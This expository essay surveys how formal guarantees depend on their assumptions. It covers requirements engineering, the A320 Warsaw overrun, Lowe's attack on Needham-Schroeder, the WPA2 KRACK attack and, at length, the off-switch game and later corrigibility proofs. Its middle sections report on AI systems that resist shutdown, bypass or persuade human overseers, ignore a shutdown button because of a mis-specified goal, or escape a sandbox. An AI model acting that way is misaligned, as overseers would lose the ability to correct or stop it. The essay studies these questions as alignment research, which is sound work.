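# How far formal AI alignment guarantees depend on their assumptions

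## What a formal guarantee states and what it takes for granted

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for showing that a system behaves as it should. An engineer writes a mathematical *specification* of what the system must do and a mathematical *model* of the system and its surroundings. A proof then shows that any system that fits the model meets the specification. Alan Turing published a proof of this kind about a computer program in 1949, and engineers have since applied the approach to processors, operating systems and the protocols that protect messages on the internet.

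Some researchers want the same for artificial intelligence. Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, includes theorems about when a machine will let people switch it off, about debates between two AIs in front of a judge, and about systems that may act only after a program has checked a proof of safety. The conclusion of such a proof is a *guarantee*. It is always conditional, because it holds only if the proof's assumptions hold, and this puts a limit on what it is worth:

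1. A valid proof shows that its conclusion is true whenever all of its assumptions are true.
2. A proof about a real system has assumptions about the world, such as what a sensor reading means or what an attacker is able to do.
3. The proof does not establish those assumptions. People support them with measurement, testing and experience.
4. So the confidence that a proof gives in its conclusion cannot exceed the confidence that people have in its assumptions, taken together.

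The guarantee depends mostly on the third premise. An engineer might try to prove the assumptions as well, but that proof would rest on further assumptions. A train's stopping distance, for example, can be derived from its speed and the friction of the rails, but the friction is then an assumption that someone has to check by measurement. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, separate proving things about a model, which mathematics can do, from showing that the model is correct, which takes evidence. Good design can replace a weak assumption with a more reliable one. Their example is a traffic light that never shows green in both directions, which prevents collisions only if drivers obey it. Steel walls that rise out of the road on red would remove the need for drivers to obey, but the walls need working motors and a power supply.

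### Zave and Jackson's scheme

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave this dependence a precise form in their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Requirements engineering is the part of software development in which people work out what a system is for. Zave and Jackson distinguish three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* condenses for students:

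- A requirement, R, is a wish about how the world should be because of the machine.
- Domain assumptions, W, describe how the world is without the machine, or in spite of it.
- A specification, S, is a demand on the machine that programmers can implement directly.

A design is sound when W and S together entail R, which logicians write W, S ⊢ R. (Godfrey and colleagues write D for W.) The machine has contact with the world only through sensors, buttons, motors and screens, so S can mention only what happens there. R usually concerns something further out in the world. Zave summed up the paper by saying that for requirements the environment "is the only thing". W has to connect the sensor to the thing people care about, so a proof about a physical system almost always needs W.

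A railway crossing example from the notes by Godfrey and colleagues illustrates the scheme. R is that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing. S is that the machine starts to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. S ensures R only when combined with two facts from W, that the gate comes down within 10 seconds and that trains travel at less than 20 metres per second. At those speeds a train needs more than 10 seconds to cover 200 metres, so the gate is down before it arrives.

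Somebody also has to specify, outside the logic, what "train" and "gate down" refer to on an actual railway. Zave and Jackson call such an informal rule a *designation*. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde describes designations as an often neglected part of formalisation, without which two people can read the same formula differently. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research in the field, repeats the advice that every term should relate to the real environment in which the system will run.

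### The A320 at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died. The accident has become the standard example of a false domain assumption, though textbooks tend to simplify it.

An A320 slows down with spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift), reverse thrust from the engines, and wheel brakes. Reverse thrust in flight would be catastrophic, so the aircraft's computers block it until the aircraft has landed. They have no direct way to detect a landing and infer it from the landing gear. In the teaching version by Godfrey and colleagues, the argument goes like this:

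- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- W₁: the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- W₂: the wheel sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the sensors send pulses.

The deduction is valid. S links reverse thrust to pulses, W₂ links pulses to turning wheels, and W₁ links turning wheels to the runway. But on a flooded runway, tyres can slide on a film of water without turning (aquaplaning), and then W₁ is false. Daniel Jackson (2018), in *a new way to think about specifications*, states the same case in three formulas, under the question of whether "correct" implies "safe". This analysis is a reconstruction made after the accident, and van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from the implicit use of a wrong domain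 property.

The actual logic was different. According to the official inquiry, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers would extend if either of two conditions held: the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were under compression, which took at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust depended on the shock absorbers alone. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, a wheel speed above 80% of a reference speed that the computer calculated. (Elsewhere the inquiry links the brakes to the 72-knot figure as well, which its own technical description rules out.) The flight recorder gives this sequence:

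| Time (UTC) | Distance from start of runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main wheels touch the runway |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose wheel touches |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilots select full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main wheels touch; the computers release the spoilers and reversers |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers reach their full angle |
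| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reverse thrust reaches full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the end of the runway |

The aircraft rolled 755 metres along the runway during the nine seconds in which its computers classified it as airborne. Clive Leyman's *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) explains why both conditions failed. The aircraft weighed about 58.9 tonnes. At 149 knots, its airspeed when the nose wheel came down, the wings were still carrying an estimated 49.5 tonnes, which left some 9.3 tonnes on all the wheels. The two shock absorbers needed 6.3 tonnes each, or 12.6 in total. The light load, worn tyres and standing water also made the tyres aquaplane, which kept the wheels from reaching the required speed.

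The aircraft was so fast because the pilots had added speed as a precaution after other crews reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Lufthansa's manual allowed an extra 20 knots. The inquiry report gives the excess as about 20 knots in one passage and about 30 in another. Its figures of 158.8 knots for the aircraft's speed and 130 for the reference speed give an excess of about 29, which is also Leyman's number.

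In the inquiry's terms, the domain assumption for the spoilers was that the aircraft is on the runway if and only if both gears carry enough load or both sets of wheels spin fast enough. The claim that load or spin occurs only on the ground protects against spoilers opening in flight, and it held at Warsaw. The converse claim, that an aircraft on the ground always shows load or spin, was false. A false assumption undermines only the conclusions that depend on it, so the system still protected against spoilers opening in flight but could not ensure that the brakes were available on the ground.

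The braking software operated according to its specification, as O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, a section of a software engineering textbook, notes. It is less clear how much the software's logic contributed to the accident. The inquiry gives the crew's decisions as the cause and adds that design features of the aircraft limited the use of the brakes. Leyman calculates that a different rule, one main gear plus the nose gear, would have avoided the overrun. His text gives a stopping distance of 2,510 metres, but this figure also assumes that the tyres do not aquaplane. With only the rule changed, his table gives 2,745 metres, which would have left only 55 metres of the 2,800-metre runway.

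### Four ways a valid proof can mislead

The Warsaw case involved a false domain assumption, which is one of four ways a valid proof can leave people with a wrong belief about a real system. The railway crossing can illustrate all four.

Sometimes the formal statement doesn't match what people meant, which is called *misformalisation*. The requirement at the crossing, R, is about the gate, but the public wants no train to hit a car. A gate that comes down on time and traps a car on the tracks still satisfies R.

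A domain assumption may be false. For example, an express train travelling at 30 metres per second covers the 200 metres in under 7 seconds and arrives while the gate is still moving.

Or the formula stays the same while the thing a symbol stands for changes, a *drift of meaning*. Suppose that "train" covered only heavy trains when the engineers wrote the proof, and that the track sensor detects every one of these. Years later the railway introduces light maintenance vehicles, which staff also call trains and which the sensor misses. Nobody has altered a line of the proof, and everything in it was true of the things it was first about. (AI researchers study a relative of this problem, in which an AI's goals lose their meaning as its picture of the world changes, under the name model splintering.)

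Finally, the program that checked the proof may have a bug. A *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean, now checks every step of many formal proofs. A small component of it, the *kernel*, accepts or rejects the proof. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. An unsound checker might accept the crossing proof for a gate that takes 12 seconds to close.

The boundaries between these are not always sharp. One could argue that an aircraft with one main wheel down has not really landed, so the A320 logic's assumption was true and the mistake was choosing a requirement that ignored half-landed aircraft. However, Leyman calculates that the load would have stayed too low for about four seconds even with the wings level and both main gears on the runway, which counts against this defence. Peter Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, suggests pairing every variable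 that represents a condition in the world with another for its sensed value. This makes such gaps easier to see, because "on the ground" and "sensed as on the ground" become different symbols, and anyone who treats them as equal has to write that down as an assumption.

Engineers use the term *trusted base* for everything that must be right in practice but that nobody has proved. It includes the specification, the hardware and usually the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions). Here, a formal argument is sloppy when its deduction is exact but its authors are careless about the statement, the domain assumptions, the designations or the checker. Exact deduction can hide this carelessness because readers tend to look for mistakes in the proof.

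### A bound on failure

The dependence of a guarantee on its assumptions also has a simple expression in probability. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be everything the guarantee needs: the domain assumptions, a machine that really meets S, designations that still hold, a sound checker. The proof shows that R is true in every situation in which all of these are true. So any situation in which R fails is one in which at least one of them fails, and a set of situations cannot be more probable than a larger set that contains it:

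P(R fails) ≤ P(some assumption fails) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + … + P(Aₙ fails)

The last step holds whether or not the assumptions are independent. If ten assumptions each have a 1% chance of failing, R has at most a 10% chance of failing. Covering misformalisation as well requires the further assumption that R, as written, secures what people wanted.

This is an upper bound and should not serve as an estimate. The exact relation is

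P(R fails) = P(some assumption fails) × P(R fails, given that some assumption fails)

and the proof gives no information about the last factor. If the gate at the crossing in fact closes in 8 seconds, a train at 24 metres per second breaks the speed assumption and still meets a closed gate. Suppose some assumption fails 10% of the time. The true failure rate could then be 10%, or a tenth of a percent, with the same proof in either case. And if express trains use the line every day, an assumption is certain to fail, the bound rises to 100%, and the proof no longer limits the risk at all, even though the crossing may work well on most days. The argument in premises has to be read in this light. A system can turn out more reliable than its assumptions, but the evidence for that must come from somewhere other than the proof.

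Putting numbers into the bound is difficult, partly because assumptions differ in kind. Van Lamsweerde separates laws of nature from hypotheses that tend to hold ("handbrakes are never used below temperatures of –50°") and from expectations about what people will do. Failures also cluster. At Warsaw a single storm front produced the windshear warnings that led the pilots to add speed, the crosswind that made them land on one wheel, and the water on the runway. An engineer who multiplied the small failure probabilities of the spoiler logic's two ways of detecting the ground would have understated the chance that both would fail. An attacker who finds the one input in a million that breaks an assumption can also supply it every time.

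The list A₁, …, Aₙ may also be incomplete. In *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems*, Harel, Aßmann and colleagues collect failures they trace to unstated assumptions. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because interacting software components used different units of measurement. A Patriot missile battery missed an incoming missile in 1991 after its clock had drifted, perhaps because its designers assumed that crews would restart it often. A proof assistant rejects a proof that uses an undeclared formal premise, but it cannot list what people took for granted when they chose the model. Van Lamsweerde describes a more active search, in which engineers negate each assumption and look for ordinary circumstances that would make the negation true. For example, a car may release its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that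 the driver then wants to leave. By negating that assumption, engineers can discover that the air conditioning also speeds up the engine on a hot day.

### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists were arguing about these limits long before anyone proposed proofs for AI. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it and use the result, whereas proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this. Proof assistants have largely answered this objection for deduction, because their kernels check each step mechanically. The article also argues that the step from an informal wish to a formal specification must itself be informal, and this point has held up better.

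Brian Cantwell Smith argued in "The Limits of Correctness" (1985) that a correctness proof relates a program to a specification but does not check whether the model of the world behind both is accurate. His example was the American early-warning station in Greenland that in 1960 reported a Soviet missile attack when its radar picked up the rising moon. James Fetzer made a related objection in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), arguing that a running program is a physical process and that logic alone cannot establish what a physical process will do.

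Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has co-written two of the main proposals for provably safe AI, thinks that scepticism of this sort has done great harm. He holds that the 1979 article set computer science back by decades, and that today's buggy and insecure software results from choosing "sloppy" engineering over proof. Software is certainly full of bugs, but the historical claim is hard to assess because verification was also slow and expensive for most of that period. The state of software today does not show how much of the problem is due to the article and how much to the expense.

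Omohundro's main argument is that proof is necessary, because a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe and powerful AIs will find whatever weaknesses it has. Smith and Fetzer denied that proof was sufficient, and both positions can be right. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, has itself described proofs as improving safety without guaranteeing it. Omohundro also accepts that proofs about physical systems need models of the world and of the attacker. But he adds that engineers can design a system so that simple assumptions hold of it, as chip makers do with their design rules, instead of modelling the world as they find it. This works best where the designers control the surroundings as well as the machine, as they do inside a chip but not on a runway in a thunderstorm.

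## The off-switch game: a theorem that an AI will accept being switched off

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues used the term *corrigible* for an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. The best they could do by adjusting an AI's goal was to make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues then proved that a robot unsure of what people want can have a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

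Their game has a human and a robot. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act at once and bypass the human, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Wait, by proposing the action and letting the human decide. If she allows it, the result is U. If she presses the switch, it is 0.

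The robot's only aim is to make the outcome as good as possible for the human. This makes the game a simple case of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which the same four researchers defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In CIRL a human and a robot receive identical payoffs, but only the human knows what the payoffs depend on, so the robot has to infer it from her behaviour. Later papers often call CIRL games *assistance games*.

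### Why waiting never loses

On its own, the robot can get E[U], the expected value of U, by acting, or 0 by switching itself off. Its best result without the human is therefore max(E[U], 0). Now suppose that it waits and that the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. The result is then max(U, 0) whatever U turns out to be, with an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from waiting is the difference:

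Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. The gain equals the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good or the expected harm from the cases where it is bad, whichever is smaller. If the robot thinks both kinds of case are possible, it strictly prefers to wait.

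For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because the human blocks the action when U is negative, so the robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the decision-theory theorem that free information never has a negative expected value, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive or negative.

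### A human who makes mistakes

Now let the human choose wrongly with probability e. Good actions go ahead with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e, so waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. This beats acting only while e is below 0.4. The limit depends on what the robot believes:

| Robot's belief about U | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting wins while |
|---|---|---|---|
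| +10 at 60%, −10 at 40% | 2 | 6 − 10e | e < 0.4 |
| +10 at 95%, −10 at 5% | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | e < 0.05 |
| +10 at 95%, −100 at 5% | 4.5 | 9.5 − 14.5e | e < 0.34 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only to a human who is less likely than it is to be wrong about the action. When the possible loss is larger than the gain, even a rather unreliable human is worth consulting. The original paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

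Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs more often when less is at stake, and Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, extend the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes. But the robot cannot learn e just by watching people, because someone who presses the switch may dislike the action or may have made a mistake, and her behaviour alone does not show which. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore describes the premise that human decisions are informative as "itself an engineering commitment". Even perfectly rational behaviour can be ambiguous. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when the same human action is best under two different goals, the robot may never become certain which goal she has.

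The gain from waiting also shrinks as the robot learns. An AI that has learned everything it can about human preferences may have no uncertainty left for a human to resolve, a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call *fully updated deference*. Designers could keep the robot artificially unsure, but then it would do less useful work.

### What the theorem assumes

Besides a human who rarely errs, the proof needs the following:

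- The robot's model of what people might want is correct.
- The human knows everything relevant that the robot knows.
- Her decision depends on U, and the robot does not influence it.
- The game has one round, and asking costs nothing.
- The robot values information in the way that standard decision theory prescribes.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the last of these assumptions, arguing that AI agents might not value learning. The assumption that there is only one round, in which the robot can question the human without penalty, is easy to break. *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a robot with 100 rounds and two possible actions, worth −1 and +1. The robot proposes the −1 action and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would obey, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on, do nothing that round and then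 propose the other action. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", fixes this case, because an order to shut down then implies that no action is worth trying.

The robot may act without asking if asking lowers the payoff. The robot that is 95% sure acting is worth +10, and otherwise expects −10, gains only 0.5 by waiting for a perfectly rational human, so it stops asking once a question lowers the payoff by more than that. Freedman and Gleave point out that people may prefer this to a household robot that asks permission before touching each cushion. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

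### A robot with the wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make an AI disregard a human's recommendation. The AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the AI calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then expects either 2 or 54 from the risky option. Both are better than 1, so it treats a recommendation to play safe as a mistake that carries no information, and takes the risky option whatever the human recommends.

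In 5% of games the error coincides with θ = 1 and causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value however the human plays. A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty AI ignores it for the same reason. If the AI is hard-coded to obey the button, the human can recommend the safe option and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But the expected loss returns if the AI can avoid the situations in which the button works.

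The theorem does not cover this AI because its beliefs about the human's values are wrong in a way that no evidence can correct. Carey objects that people need an off switch mainly when other safeguards have failed, and a badly specified goal is one of the most likely failures. Gleave replies, in the discussion of the 2022 post, that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. That is true, but here the same error can both make the AI dangerous and remove its reason to obey. Engineers can give the AI a wider range of hypotheses about human values, though Carey notes that reasoning over all of them is intractable. He would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even when the rest of the system contains large errors.

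### A robot that sees more than the human

The robot's model can be entirely correct and the human perfectly rational, and the robot may still do better by not asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an AI that has obtained some code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

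| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a user with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The expected payoff across all four cases is 1. The AI can do better by running older code without asking and asking only about newer code. The payoffs in the four cases are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4. Under this policy, the user can also infer from being asked that the code is new.

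Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the user knows only the first digit of her version number, but stops asking in half the cases once she knows the full number. However, if the AI can report everything it has observed to the human, there is an optimal strategy in which it always defers.

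In these examples, bypassing the human benefits her on average, but only because the AI shares her payoffs. If it has Carey's sign error, she has lost the chance to stop it. The choice between a higher expected payoff and a reliable switch depends on how much people trust the AI's model of their values, which the game takes as given.

### A robot that can influence the human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human whose reply does not depend on U. If she allows the action with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. This happens when the robot can talk her into anything. In the 60% example, a robot that always gets her consent gets 2 from waiting, the same as from acting. The switch still works and the human still makes a decision, but the gain of 4 from waiting is gone because her decision no longer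 depends on her preference.

A robot that met all the other assumptions would avoid persuading the human, since that would destroy information worth 4 to it. The risk is greater if the robot is already almost certain of U, because it then has little to lose. The risk is greater still if its designers used recorded approval to measure U, because U then measures only whether the human said yes, which the robot can influence directly through persuasion.

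Garber and colleagues show that an AI serving a person's interests could prefer to keep her less informed, because giving her more information can lead to worse results if she does not consider why the AI has asked her. *Human Decision-making Is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) finds that manipulative AI agents can also steer people's choices, based on an experiment in which 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with neutral or manipulative agents. The manipulative agents' most common tactic was to make people feel good, which accounted for 30% of the tactics in financial decisions and 46% in emotional ones.

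### Proofs of corrigibility since 2025

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different route and rewards the AI directly for waiting. The AI maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, in descending order of weight: waiting for approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Waiting scores +1 on the first, while acting without approval or switching itself off scores −1. The proof takes any policy that sometimes makes one of these bad moves and replaces the move with waiting. The AI's expected total then rises by at least

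P(bad move) × (2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅)

where α₁ to α₅ are the weights and B is the largest possible size of the task utility. Designers choose weights that make the bracket positive, so the best policy always waits.

This proof drops three assumptions of the original theorem: that the AI is uncertain about human preferences, that the human is rational, and that the human is as well informed as the AI. It assumes instead that designers have specified all five utilities correctly, so errors like those Carey describes are still possible. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible AI can do harm even when it waits for the human's decision. In his example, the human approves everything, including an action worth −2 when shutdown is worth −1. To guarantee a benefit, he adds an assumption called "Vigilance", under which the human presses the switch whenever the action looks worse than shutdown on her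 information, and this restores much of the assumption that the human is rational.

A real AI would have to learn the five utilities from data, and the theorems allow for some error. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorems limit the worst error in any possible situation. A system with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong in rare situations.

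The extension to many rounds holds only for an AI that gives little weight to future rewards. The discount factor γ is the weight that the AI gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Nayebi acknowledges that increasing α₁ cannot satisfy the conditions once γ reaches 1/2, but the conditions in the 2025 version are stricter. They require a safety margin smaller than α₄ to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum larger than 4α₄, which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. Such an AI gives a reward two steps away less than 1/81 of the weight of an immediate one. The multi-step guarantee of benefit also requires every safe step to have an expected task utility of at least B, the highest value possible. At exactly B, the formula for the permitted error gives zero, so the guarantee does not cover an AI that has learned its utilities imperfectly.

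Patience matters elsewhere too. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause their shutdown button to be pressed or prevent it from being pressed. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, notes that patience can strengthen this incentive. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) deals with patience by setting the discount factor γ to zero. It scores each action by its long-run value as if the AI had refused any update to its goal, then adds a small bonus for accepting updates. The AI can still plan ahead, but it gains nothing by making sacrifices to protect its current goal. The construction doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about values, but it assumes that the AI can refuse updates without giving anything up.

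Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, also drop the need for prior uncertainty. In their many-round game, an AI that gains by acting more autonomously cannot thereby make the human worse off. This result assumes that the two players' payoffs are linked in a particular way and that deferring lowers the AI's payoff, conditions that are left to designers to arrange. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, keep uncertainty and add priorities that no amount of task reward can outweigh. *The Law of Stop* points out that their solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope when the AI stops.

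These proofs do not all concern the same property. Thornley's definition requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause a press of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the Shutdown Problem* (2026) allows the agent to cause a press, since people might want an AI to encourage shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, goes further by proposing an AI whose main goal is to be shut down. Developers would keep it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with a shutdown button just outside. An AI capable of escaping would press the button, which would warn developers before they built anything more dangerous. Conitzer gives an informal theorem that developers would then never create a dangerous AI. The theorem assumes that they have anticipated every dangerous capability, that capabilities do not jump suddenly,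 that the AI really pursues shutdown, and that people stop building stronger systems after the warning.

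## Two proved security protocols that were later broken

A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages by which two computers check each other's identity or agree on a secret key. Attackers can make money by breaking one, whereas hardly anyone has yet had a reason to try to defeat the theorems about switching off an AI. The two protocols below each had a published proof, but researchers later found attacks on both, neither of which depended on a wrong step in the deduction.

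### Three messages from 1978

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published their protocol in 1978. It relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key but only Bob has the secret key that decrypts it. Alice, who starts the conversation, and Bob each invent a *nonce*, a random number for use in a single run. Write Na and Nb for the two nonces, and {…}Kb for a message encrypted with Bob's public key. The core of the protocol is then:

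1. Alice → Bob: {Na, Alice}Kb
2. Bob → Alice: {Na, Nb}Ka
3. Alice → Bob: {Nb}Kb

Only Bob can read the first message, so Alice concludes that whoever sends Na back is Bob. Only Alice can read the second, so Bob concludes that whoever sends Nb back is Alice. The two can then put the nonces into later messages as a kind of password. (Four further messages fetch the public keys from a server.)

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, turned this reasoning into a proof. Their logic tracks what each participant is entitled to believe as messages arrive. One of its rules, for example, is that if you believe only you and Joe know a secret, you should believe that any encrypted message containing it comes from Joe. They assumed that Alice and Bob trust the server about keys, and that each regards their own nonce as new and as a secret between the two of them. From this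 they derived that:

- Alice and Bob each know the other's public key.
- Alice believes that Bob regards Nb as a secret that only the two of them share.
- Bob believes that Alice regards Na as such a secret.

The exercise exposed an assumption that the keys from the server are current, which an attacker can violate by replaying an old message. Burrows and colleagues allow for hostile intruders but make "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", where a principal is any person, computer or service that takes part. They add later that a malicious participant could give the keys to someone else.

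### Lowe's attack

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, considered an intruder who is also an ordinary user of the network. Call him Ivan. He has his own public key, Ki, and can intercept messages and send new ones. The attack begins when Alice opens a normal conversation with him:

1. Alice → Ivan: {Na, Alice}Ki. Ivan decrypts this and learns Na.
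2. Ivan, posing as Alice → Bob: {Na, Alice}Kb.
3. Bob → Alice: {Na, Nb}Ka. Ivan intercepts the message but cannot read it.
4. Ivan → Alice: {Na, Nb}Ka. He forwards Bob's message unchanged, and it looks exactly like the reply Alice expects from Ivan.
5. Alice → Ivan: {Nb}Ki. Alice has decrypted Nb and now hands it to him.
6. Ivan, posing as Alice → Bob: {Nb}Kb.

Bob believes he is talking to Alice, and Ivan knows both nonces. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, Ivan can use the nonces to order a transfer of £1,000 from Alice's account to his own. Ivan has not broken any encryption, and Alice has followed the protocol correctly throughout.

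The proof does not apply because Bob's conclusion about Alice requires everyone with access to the nonces to be honest. Alice regards Na as a secret she shares with Ivan, and Bob's assumption that only he and Alice know Nb becomes false at step 5.

The translation into logic hid the problem further. Burrows and colleagues rewrote each message as a formula before analysing it. Their version of Bob's reply includes the statement that Nb is a secret shared by Alice and Bob, but the real reply contains only two numbers. If Alice received the formula while talking to Ivan, she would notice Bob's name and stop, so the protocol in the proof was safer than the real one. Burrows and colleagues allowed a message to stand for a statement if the recipient can deduce that the sender believed the statement. Alice can make that deduction here only if nobody forwards messages from one conversation into another.

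Lowe's repair adds the missing name to the real message, which becomes {Bob, Na, Nb}Ka. At step 4 Alice now finds Bob's name where she expects Ivan's, so she does not reply.

Lowe checked the repair in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996) with FDR, a program that tests whether a specification permits every sequence of events in a model. His specification allowed Bob to complete a run with Alice only if Alice had started one with Bob. The model included an intruder who could intercept, replay and invent messages, and could also take part under his own identity. For the original protocol, FDR found the attack described above. It also confirmed the other half of the guarantee, that Ivan cannot pose as Bob to Alice.

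FDR checked the repaired protocol only for a system with one initiator and one responder, each taking part in a single run, and found no attack. Lowe then proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on this small one. He states that the result still assumes the intruder cannot guess keys, secret keys stay secret, and nobody can cut an encrypted message into usable pieces. The last assumption can fail with cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages, and Lowe says his proof does not cover that case.

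### Who counts as a participant

Lowe describes the 1989 proof as "incorrect". A more generous reading is that it was a proof about honest participants, and people kept trusting it after participants had stopped being reliably honest. When one organisation runs a network, nearly everyone with a key may also be trusted. But anyone can obtain a key once the network is open to shops, banks and strangers, so the word "principal" has come to designate people whom the proof was never about, although no formula has changed.

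There is little historical evidence for this reading. Lowe mentions the growing commercial and financial use of the internet as a reason to get protocols right, but he does not say that it changed what the word meant. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao had already described a cheating insider, an attacker who is a legitimate user of the network, in 1983, and Burrows and colleagues cite their work. So Burrows and colleagues probably left insiders out by choice in 1989, and the drift was mainly in how other people applied their result.

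### WPA2: a secret key used twice

WPA2 is the security protocol that most Wi-Fi networks came to use from the mid-2000s. A phone and an access point (usually a router) start with a shared master key, which on a home network comes from the password. They then carry out a four-way handshake:

1. The access point sends a nonce.
2. The phone replies with its own nonce. Each side calculates a session key from the master key and the two nonces.
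3. The access point confirms that it has the session key. The phone *installs* the key, meaning that it starts to encrypt data with it.
4. The phone acknowledges this, and the access point installs the key too.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved the handshake secure. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the paper showed that the handshake produces a strong secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages and replays them. Other researchers had proved the encryption that follows secure, provided that a device never uses the same packet number twice with the same key.

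At Mathy Vanhoef's doctoral thesis defence in July 2016, an examiner asked whether WPA2 was really secure. Vanhoef answered that it seemed so, because it had a security proof and there had been no attacks in 14 years (Vanhoef, 2017, *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*). Vanhoef later noticed the line of code in the OpenBSD operating system that installs the key, and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. This led to the key reinstallation attack (KRACK), which Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in 2017.

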